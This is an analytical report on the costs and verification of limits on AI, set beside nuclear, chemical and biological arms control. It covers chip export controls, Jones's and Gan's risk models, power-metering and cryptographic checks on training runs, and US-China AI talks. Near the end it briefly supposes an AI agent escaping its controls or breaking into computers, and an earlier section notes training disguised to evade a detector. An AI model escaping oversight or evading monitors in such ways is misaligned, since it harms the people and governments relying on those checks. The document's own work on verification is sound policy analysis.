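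In late November 2026 the working group had one week of negotiations left, from 7 to 11 December, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026). It must report to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but warned that the whole process might collapse without an agreement. According to CBW Events, individual delegates were already wondering whether another forum might work better. In its report, Richard Guthrie suggested the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of the convention's disputed Article X.

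## Estimates of what restriction saves and costs

The American chemical industry could put a price on staying outside the chemical weapons ban, but governments seldom have such a figure when they consider a limit. Most estimates depend more on a guess about what would happen without the limit than on the accounting.

### What fewer weapons could save

Military budgets set an upper bound on the savings. In 2025 the United States spent $954 billion on its forces, China an estimated $336 billion and Russia an estimated $190 billion, according to SIPRI. SIPRI works from open sources and has to estimate spending where governments publish little. About 79 per cent of Russia's national defence budget was classified.

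Only part of this money pays for weapons, because SIPRI's totals include soldiers' pay, pensions, peacekeeping and military aid to other countries. The totals exclude the cost of destroying weapons, which a treaty may increase. Lower military spending is not evidence of arms control. American spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, mainly because the country approved no new financial military aid for Ukraine.

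*Atomic Audit*, a four-year study at the Brookings Institution, gives a more detailed account for nuclear weapons and estimates that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on them. Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* gives the total as $5,481 billion in 1996 dollars, or $5,821 billion with the expected cost of dismantling weapons and cleaning up waste. That was roughly 29 per cent of all American military spending from 1940 to 1996, according to *Nuclear Reckoning*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology.

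The total is inexact because the government never kept a full record. According to Schwartz (1998), in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*, the researchers had to guess how much of the cost of ordinary forces was for nuclear weapons. They assumed 15 per cent, which came to $1.2 trillion. Assuming 20 per cent would have added $400 billion. Schwartz calls this share the biggest unknown in the study and suspects that the true figure was much higher in the 1950s and 1960s, so he treats the total as a minimum.

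By the study's figures, a treaty that reduced warheads but let each side keep its missiles and bombers would save little. Producing plutonium, enriched uranium and other bomb materials cost $165.5 billion from 1948 to 1996, or 3 per cent of the total. About 86 per cent went on missiles, bombers and other launch systems, defences against attack, and the means of targeting and controlling the arsenal, so limits on these could save the most.

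Schwartz estimates that if Russia did not ratify START II, a treaty to reduce long-range warheads, the United States might keep thousands of extra warheads on alert, at a cost of perhaps $1 billion a year or more. The treaty would therefore have saved around 3 per cent of the roughly $35 billion a year that the United States was spending on its nuclear forces and their legacy in 1998. Annual nuclear costs had already fallen by an estimated $22 billion since 1990, but the Cold War had ended in the meantime, and nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the treaties of the period.

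American nuclear spending is now rising again. CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025), from the budget office of the US Congress, puts the cost of existing plans at $946 billion over ten years. That is about $95 billion a year, roughly a tenth of current American military spending. CBO breaks the total down as follows:

| Purpose | Cost, 2025–2034 |
|---|---|
| Operating and sustaining nuclear forces | $357 billion |
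| New missiles, bombers, submarines and their weapons | $309 billion |
| Command, communications and early warning | $79 billion |
| Weapons laboratories and factories | $72 billion |
| Allowance for costs above budget | $129 billion |

The projection is 25 per cent higher than the one from 2023, which covered an earlier ten-year period. It may be too low, because it leaves out an 81 per cent cost overrun on the Sentinel missile, as Landay reported for Reuters.

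The $946 billion is closer to the cost of a modern arsenal under a treaty than to the cost of having no arms control. American officials drew up these plans by March 2024, when New START still limited the arsenal. A new treaty would save whatever the United States would otherwise spend on top of that sum.

### How much civilian income is at stake

Annual sales are the easiest way to compare industries that a limit might affect. The table compares them with world output, which SIPRI's numbers imply is about $115 trillion. The figures for medicines and chemicals are rounded industry estimates from around 2024, and the one for nuclear power assumes that reactors sell 2,700 terawatt-hours a year at $70 per megawatt-hour.

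| Industry | Annual sales | Compared with world output |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear electricity | $190 billion | 0.2% |
| Medicines, including biotechnology drugs | $1,700 billion | 1.5% |
| Chemicals | $5,500 billion | 5% |
| Nvidia's data-centre products | $430 billion | 0.4% |
| AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic | $135 billion | 0.1% |

Sales overstate an industry's contribution to national income, especially in chemicals, where companies sell many of their products to one another. Adding the two AI rows would also count some of the same dollars twice, because AI developers use their income to rent computing power from companies that use the money to buy chips.

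The AI figures are the newest and the least settled. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run large AI models, reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110 per cent in a year. The table shows four times this unaudited quarterly figure. The revenue figures for AI developers come from unnamed sources, cited in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) and in an August Reuters report that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Annualised revenue projects a recent period's revenue over a full year, so it is not money the company has already earned.

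AI is still a much smaller business than chemicals, whose companies accepted international inspections. This weakens the argument that AI is too valuable to limit. However, the chemical weapons ban restricted almost none of the industry's trade. The share of AI income at risk would depend on the rule, and some researchers claim that a pause in training new models would preserve most of that income.

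Current sales measure the value of existing AI systems, but investors are spending far more on future ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, though not all of it for AI, according to a Tom's Hardware count after the first quarter. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), also from Tom's Hardware, reports that by late October Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier. These promises reflect the sales Nvidia expects, and customers could still buy less. They also give Nvidia, its suppliers and its lenders a strong reason to oppose a limit on future systems, even one that left today's models on sale.

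### American controls on AI chips for China

US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, offer a rough natural experiment because companies report every quarter how much business they have lost. American companies could still use the chips at home, so the losses show what it costs to deny AI hardware to a rival, but not what it would cost a country to limit its own AI industry.

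| Date | American rule | What Nvidia reported |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | Licences required for its best chips | Up to $400 million of sales at risk in one quarter |
| October 2023 | Rules extended to slower chips it had designed for China | No large effect expected at first, because other customers wanted the chips |
| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20, a still weaker chip | A $4.5 billion charge and $2.5 billion of unshipped orders in one quarter; about $8 billion of lost sales expected in the next |
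| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the stronger H200 | $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October |

The loss in 2025 was large because Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and could not easily sell its inventory elsewhere. A company that loses a Chinese order can keep its revenue if other buyers are waiting for the same chip.

President Trump announced the change on the H200 in December 2025, after a meeting with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff when the chips passed through the country. The tariff made part of a security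 restriction a source of public revenue. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

China then limited the trade. In July 2026 H200 deliveries were still negligible, although more Chinese companies had American licences (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips arrived in August, but buyers had to keep most of their allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved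 H200 AI Chips To China*.

The count of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion of sales had paid for all of them, each chip would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales in other quarters, or the count may be too high.

On 16 November the United States moved to restrict sales to foreign data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, and gave no reason (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, while the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because demand exceeded supply (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia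 Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). Both forecasts could be right if Jefferies counted only the lost orders and Kress also counted the new orders that would replace them.

Huang argued that the controls harmed the United States by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Chinese AI companies that could not buy American chips had to buy domestic ones, and their money helped pay for better ones. James describes Chinese chips as already dominating the home market. Beijing kept American chips out even when Washington allowed them in, which is the main difficulty for this argument. China might have favoured its own producers anyway, although four years of American restrictions gave it a good reason to.

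Supporters of the controls think a lead in AI is worth the lost sales. The cost has been low so far. Licensed sales to China were only 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter, and even the top of the Jefferies range is less than the United States plans to spend each year on nuclear weapons.

It is much less certain whether the controls created a lead. The founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Yet DeepSeek soon produced a model that rivalled leading American ones, using a slower Nvidia chip that the first version of the rules had allowed. Chinese companies also rented chips abroad, a gap in the rules worth tens of billions of dollars a year if Jefferies is roughly right. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the leading country's advantage at four to eight months, but some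 of that lead would probably exist without any controls. The evidence shows that the controls made computing power scarcer in China, but it is too weak to show how many months they slowed Chinese AI by.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

If future AI systems greatly accelerate economic growth, a country that limits AI might give up far more than lost sales. The same systems might also cause a catastrophe. Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the extra growth.

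In Jones's simplest model, advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of use also brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works. One year of growth at 10 per cent instead of 2 per cent would add about 8 per cent to output, over three times what the world spends on its armed forces.

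A planner who cares equally about everyone chooses how long to use the AI. The best time to stop is when

v(c) = g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption to be about $40,000, so v(c) starts at roughly 6. With g at 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 10. The planner therefore lets the AI run until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the right-hand side is 5, and the planner never starts.

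How long it takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. An extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who is twice as rich if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. With γ at 1, people keep gaining substantially from more consumption, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is 33 per cent. With γ at 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the total risk is 4 per cent.

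In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start and calculates the highest chance of extinction at which the gamble would still be worth taking.

| γ | 10 per cent growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10 per cent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The middle row shows why even unlimited wealth may justify only a small risk. With Jones's numbers, his formula gives a value of 325 for a future with ordinary growth, about 342 for one with 10 per cent growth and 350 for one with infinite consumption. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much better off money can make people, and Americans are already close to it. Growth of 10 per cent improves the future's value by only about 5 per cent, so risking everything for it makes sense only if the chance of losing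 is below about 5 per cent.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because they are not subject to that limit. If AI also halved the death rate, the value of the future in the same calculation would rise to about 458, and a 29 per cent risk of extinction would be acceptable. Much of the apparent case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends on medical gains rather than higher incomes.

The model leaves out several things that might make the planner more cautious. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though many people think extinction is worse. He also leaves out research that could make AI safer, which would give the planner a reason to wait.

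Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes up that second omission. He calculates from the value Americans put on their own safety that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per person. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 per cent of output a year on reducing AI's existential risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight, provided that the money makes AI safer. One per cent of output in the United States is about $300 billion a year, three times the planned nuclear budget.

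Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates what a slower pace would cost the customers of one AI company. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan considers a rule under which the company puts all its computing power into safety research for up to a year, then develops its models at the original pace. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a year's delay would let the company do the same development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

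In one version of this plan, the risk falls to 8 per cent and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. But they lose all of it in the first two years, which would be very hard on a company with debts. If safety research is more productive than this version assumes, customers might lose only about 4 per cent over five years. Gan's figures depend on that productivity, which nobody has measured.

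### Why rivals may take more risk than a planner would

Jones and Gan both look for the best choice for a single decision-maker. Gan's model includes a rival only as a deadline, which limits the leader to a year's delay. Real governments decide separately, and each bears only part of the harm it may cause.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states each have a future worth 100. A state that develops advanced AI gains 5 from growth and, if it alone does so, takes another 8 from its rival through greater power. Each state that develops AI also adds a 6 per cent chance of a catastrophe that destroys both states.

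| | Rival holds back | Rival develops AI |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 100 | 86 |
| State develops AI | 106 | 93 |

By these numbers, the first state expects to do better by developing AI whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both develop it and each ends up with 93, when both could have had 100. A planner in charge of both states would develop nothing. The British memorandum about the railway to Seistan described the same problem, except that the harm there was wasted money rather than a catastrophe.

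Formal models reach similar results. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once the market for advanced AI is large enough, companies race to build it even though they expect success to leave them worse off. A larger market can therefore make the industry more dangerous without making it more worthwhile. Tan argues in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are speeding up because each fears that the other will develop advanced AI first, even though the usual theory of investment treats great uncertainty as a reason to wait.

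Rivals may also disagree about how much risk to accept because one is poorer. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and should be more willing to gamble. In his simplest model, with γ at 2, a country with half the American level of consumption would run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11 per cent risk of extinction, compared with 4 per cent for the United States. Its choice would put other countries at risk too. Two governments that agreed about all the facts could therefore want different limits, and the richer one might have to pay for the stricter limit.

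### Savings and losses by technology

Restricting nuclear weapons saves an uncertain amount, but within a known range. Restricting biological and chemical weapons saves little, and the deciding factor is how much an inspection would expose. For AI, the largest figures for both savings and costs are forecasts.

| Technology | Possible saving | Civilian income at stake | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
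| Nuclear | Part of an American budget of $95 billion a year; perhaps $1 billion a year from START II | Electricity worth about $190 billion a year, which existing treaties protect | What each side would build without a treaty |
| Biological | Small, because the weapons are cheap | Little of the $1,700 billion in yearly medicine sales, apart from leaked trade secrets | What those secrets are worth |
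| Chemical | Small, and destroying old stocks costs money | Little of the $5,500 billion in yearly sales; American companies feared losing $600 million a year by staying outside the ban | The industry made that estimate itself |
| AI | Unknown, because SIPRI's totals do not separate military AI | Part of about $430 billion a year in Nvidia's data-centre sales and $135 billion from two developers, plus the income from future systems | How much future AI will add to growth, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe |

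## Engineering studies of verifying limits on AI

A country would lose less income from a limit on AI if inspectors could enforce a narrow rule. Most proposals distinguish between training, which builds a model by computation on data, and inference, which runs the finished model for users. A government that restricted only training could let companies keep selling their existing models, but the rule would do little about the dangers those models pose. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that governments would need to concentrate on inference if developers have already trained dangerous systems.

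### Why proposals target computing hardware

People can copy an AI model as a file and pass on a new training method in conversation, but the chips that train large models are much harder to hide. The statistician William Fithian estimated in an interview with Nautilus that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its leading model. A data centre for that many chips needs a large power supply and cooling system. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs nearly $40 billion, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

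The chips also depend on a few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing them, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML relies on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Fithian says China can build the second-best type of machine but still needs foreign components. Buyers leave records too, because a business that spends millions on computers will normally report the purchase to reduce its taxes.

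The same chips can do both training and inference, so satellite images can reveal a data centre but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, large clusters are easy to see but their uses are hard to distinguish. Engineers therefore need a way to learn what the chips are doing without learning everything about the work.

### Daley's agreement to declare large training runs

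Daley examines a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that would require each to declare large training runs in advance, without capping their size. Each country could keep developing AI but would have some warning of what the other was doing.

The duty to declare would depend on the amount of computation, which is roughly

computation = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

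Suppose a company trains a model for 150 days on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40 per cent of this capacity. The run takes about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the threshold were 10²⁶, the company would have to declare the run. With 10,000 chips, the company would take about 290 days to reach the threshold.

National laws would require AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that they could not secretly alter. A technical body governed by both countries would receive narrow reports on chip use and check them against chip inventories and other evidence. If the evidence did not match, the body could ask for managed access to a site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and how to respond. They would also need help from other countries that host advanced chips, because a company could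 otherwise train its model abroad.

A monitor might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing, to confirm that a run stayed below the threshold. It could learn from the same information how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do military or intelligence work. By combining even brief reports with satellite pictures, hiring records and published research, the monitor could work out how often a laboratory runs experiments.

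Daley adds that better analysis can worsen this transparency–security trade-off. Software that detects hidden training from the data can also find more secrets in it, and a rival could store the data until it had better software. A government that fears this will release less data. Its rival then becomes less certain about compliance and asks for more access, which makes the first government still more cautious.

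In Coe and Vaynman's model, better monitoring could prevent a deal. In the earlier worked example, a deal was safe only if inspections raised the monitoring state's value from a conflict by no more than about 7 per cent. Software that doubled the chance of detection but raised that value by 8 per cent would rule the deal out. Better software could also make a deal possible if it detected cheating from much less data, because inspectors would need less access and might learn fewer secrets. Daley argues from the logic and history of arms control, so he does not show which effect would be larger for AI.

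Daley also doubts that engineers can settle how much verification is enough. During the test-ban talks, opponents stressed that a state might muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity, while supporters stressed how hard this would be. Both sides had technical arguments but disagreed about how much risk to accept. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise cite every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests the more practical standard of making cheating detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance becomes the better choice.

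Detecting violations quickly matters more for AI than for many weapons, because a state can copy a finished model. Inspectors who discover a prohibited training run a month after it ends may be unable to undo the damage. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that the parties can increase in steps.

### What engineers have built and measured

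Baker compared AI with nuclear arms control in 2023 and concluded that verification could become about as manageable as it had been for nuclear weapons, provided that engineers found secure and affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing private information. Most tools for doing this were still ideas at the time. Engineers have since built and measured some of the parts, but nobody has demonstrated a complete system that rival governments could use.

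One approach is to measure electricity use. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat the same cycle of work, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that uses a meter outside the chips to detect this rhythm. It found training that an operator had disguised as inference, and over a long run it caught most such attempts within a day, which would be early enough to interrupt a run that takes months. It still worked against many kinds of disguise, but one made it less effective.

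Metering power should expose less than inspecting the computation itself, because a power meter does not record the model or the customers' data. But the method applies to synchronous training, in which the chips work in step, on machines whose power the inspectors can measure, and it cannot find an undeclared data centre.

Cryptographers offer a different approach, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could prove that it had carried out a declared computation while keeping its model and data private. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured six programs that produce such proofs. The programs work, but producing the proofs still takes a lot of computing power, especially for large models.

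Xia and colleagues also found that the slowest step changes with the type of proof and the length of the input, so a chip that speeds up one step may help less than its makers expect. If a step takes 60 per cent of the time, making it ten times as fast still leaves 46 per cent of the original time. Even a fast proof would cover only the computation that the developer declared. Inspectors would still need a reliable count of the chips to know whether others were running undeclared computation.

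Daley cites tests in which researchers measured how much information a verification method leaked, and then reduced the leak, for six narrowly defined tasks. Measuring and reducing disclosure is more useful than relying on an inspector's promise to ignore secrets. But the tests do not show how much a hostile state could learn by repeating its questions for years and combining the answers with its own intelligence.

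Confirming that ordinary AI chips are doing only inference is further from practical use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, sets out three possible standards and argues that a system would have to meet at least one to slow training substantially:

- proof that accounts for more than 95 per cent of the computation;
- wiping the machines' memory every few minutes;
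- repeating computations to check their outputs, until less than 0.01 per cent of the channel's capacity could carry hidden data.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards, which are one person's judgement based on the training methods of the time.

The cost of these checks is also uncertain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews ways to build controls into chips but leaves out the extra chip area, electricity and manufacturing work they would need. Those costs would affect whether chipmakers accepted the controls.

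### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause." Chipmakers would stop making chips that can train leading models and make only chips for inference. Countries could keep running existing AI systems, and even expand their use, while the hardware for training new ones disappeared.

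Training and inference share some operations, but training also adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, a co-author, told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict operations that training requires. It could also block any model that had not passed a safety review. A stricter version would build one approved model permanently into the chip, so nobody could load another.

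Companies have begun to make this second kind. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has put a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, into a chip called the HC1. According to *Hardwired*, an article on the Substack newsletter AI Central, the company claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. No independent tests of that claim had appeared by the time of the article. The HC1 also has room for adapters, small additions that change how a model behaves, so a regulator might have to approve these as well as the model.

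*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers in China, presents a research design for a similar chip. The HC1 shows that a model-specific chip can work, but it does not show that a company could make one for a model as large as Astra at a reasonable price.

The plan has several stages:

1. The United States and China agree to pause the training of new leading models, and preferably other countries join.
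2. Manufacturers stop making training-capable chips. Governments also control the sale of lithography machines and some materials.
3. Governments find and register existing chips, and inspectors check that their owners do not use them to train new leading models.
4. Factories produce inference-only chips in quantity, and owners phase out the old chips.

Holliday suggests a pause of about ten years. Three of the authors write in Mint that it could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They would allow some chips capable of training AI in internationally governed research centres, where scientists would declare their work.

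Other plans rely more on monitoring the chips that already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines limits on training computation with chip tracking. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, as a stopgap, a government could require companies to use all their computing power for inference. This rule could start sooner than a hardwired pause, but a company could resume training as soon as the rule ended or inspectors stopped looking. Replacing the chips would slow a return to training.

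### How much income would continue

The paper argues that most of today's AI income comes from running models, which a hardwired pause would still allow. It also predicts that some costs would fall. Developers now replace their leading models so often that a chip built for one model soon loses its value. If the same models stayed in use for ten years, more companies could justify making specialised chips for them.

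Developers would also save on training. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an estimate that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest runs will each cost more than $1 billion by 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their present revenue from existing models, so a pause need not reduce it immediately.

The larger loss would be the income from models never trained. Customers would miss any new abilities, and existing models would slowly go out of date. Software can look up recent facts for a model, but developers could not retrain it to correct a deeper weakness. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He cited the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it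 first. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, wants a pause as soon as possible because he thinks making more advanced systems safe will take many years. Amodei's company would lose future sales under a pause, but that does not disprove his point about the lost benefits.

A long pause would also change how companies compete. Mint warns that developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists. Their revenue might then remain strong while customers paid high prices, so it would be a poor measure of what a country gained or lost.

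Companies have already invested heavily in chips that the plan would phase out. *After the AI Crash* (2026) counts more than 3,000 data centres that companies are planning or building in the United States. Suppose one costs $40 billion, including $25 billion for chips, which the owner writes off evenly over five years. Scrapping the chips after two years would leave $15 billion still to be written off, compared with $5 billion after four years. The owner could use the chips for inference until then, and the building and power supply would still be useful afterwards, so a gradual phase-out could avoid much of the loss.

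Chipmakers would have a harder transition. Nvidia has large commitments to its suppliers, and factories cannot switch immediately to an unfinished design. If governments halted production of current chips before the new ones were ready, the supply of computing power for inference would stop growing for a time. The paper's case for keeping income from existing models therefore depends on the order and timing of the stages as well as on what the new chips can do.

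### Running existing models for longer

Some improvements need no new training. A company can let a model work longer on a problem or have it try many times and choose the best answer. If a model solves a problem on 5 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Repeated attempts work best when a user can easily recognise a correct answer, such as a computer program that passes its tests.

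This is an economic argument for the hardwired pause, because customers could keep gaining from cheaper inference even if the models stayed the same. It is also a security weakness, since a hostile user could gain in the same way. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that developers can match the performance of leading models with models trained below a common regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations by using more computation for inference. A rule based on training alone would miss those improvements.

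Holliday points out that existing models could not use inference-only chips to train their successors. Models running on these chips could still help people write software, attack computer networks or look for better training methods. Governments worried about these uses would have to decide which models to approve and how much inference to allow, and stricter rules would reduce the civilian income that the plan was designed to keep.

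### More efficient training

According to the paper, a state that wanted to go well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to pretend throughout that they were being used for something else. Krueger, one of the paper's authors and a campaigner for an indefinite pause, says in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips. His figure comes from an analysis of what governments could do, since nobody has carried out a census of the chips.

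Better training methods would make small numbers of missing chips more important over time. The table shows how many chips would later be enough to repeat Astra's training run in the same number of months, starting from an estimate of about 100,000 chips for the original run. The rates of improvement are assumptions.

| Training efficiency doubles every | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
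|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 42,000 | 18,000 |
| 2 years | 18,000 | 3,100 |
| 1 year | 3,100 | 100 |

If the world had 20 million training-capable chips, also an assumed number, 0.1 per cent would be 20,000. If efficiency doubled every two years, those chips could repeat the Astra run within five years. The missing chips would probably belong to many different owners, and some would fail as they aged. Repeating the run would only match an existing model, and a run with ten times as much effective computation would need ten times as many chips. Still, efficiency gains may make a census that is good enough in the first year of a pause inadequate by the tenth.

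Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that pause AI development but keep adding computing power. If one secretly resumes, the other has to discover this and respond in time. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that was still paused. After two years of growth in computing power, it would need less than six months. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

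| Gan's assumptions | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

These results illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and counts only the resources spent on monitoring. The agreement might fail sooner if the model also counted the harm from exposed secrets.

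A hardwired pause would remove the main cause of Gan's shrinking response time, because countries would stop adding training-capable chips and gradually retire the ones they had. But a better training method has much the same effect as more chips. The pause should slow the search for better methods, since researchers would have fewer large clusters to test them on. Nobody has measured how large that slowdown would be, and whether ten years is realistic could depend on it.

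## What governments have agreed and refused on AI

No two governments have agreed to limit the training of AI models or to inspect each other's data centres. Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed on several smaller steps, but neither has accepted a limit on its own AI development. Their choices show which measures the two leading AI powers find undemanding enough to accept today. They are weaker evidence of how either would respond to a serious offer of a mutual slowdown, because neither has publicly proposed one.

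### Official talks and an incident channel

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). They gave up little, since neither government had shown any wish to let a computer launch its missiles. Both could still use AI in early-warning systems and to advise the people who decide. War on the Rocks describes dangers in these uses too, such as a false alarm or advice that favours escalation.

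American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that more than two years passed without another official dialogue. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and settled more of the details in Washington in September.

The two governments describe the September agreement in similar terms. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two steps but used the term AI.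 In its account of the leaders' meeting, China also stressed that AI must stay under human control.

Neither text specifies which incidents a government should report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the American broadcaster VOA that he expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for sharing the reports.

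To explain in an incident report how an AI agent escaped its controls, a government might have to reveal secrets about what the model can do and which safeguards failed. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. An unrelated dispute could also end the channel. China ended talks on climate change in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.

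Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described the planned dialogue on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Sharing test methods could reveal more than sharing an incident report, because a country's tests show which abilities it worries about. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls and access to American models.

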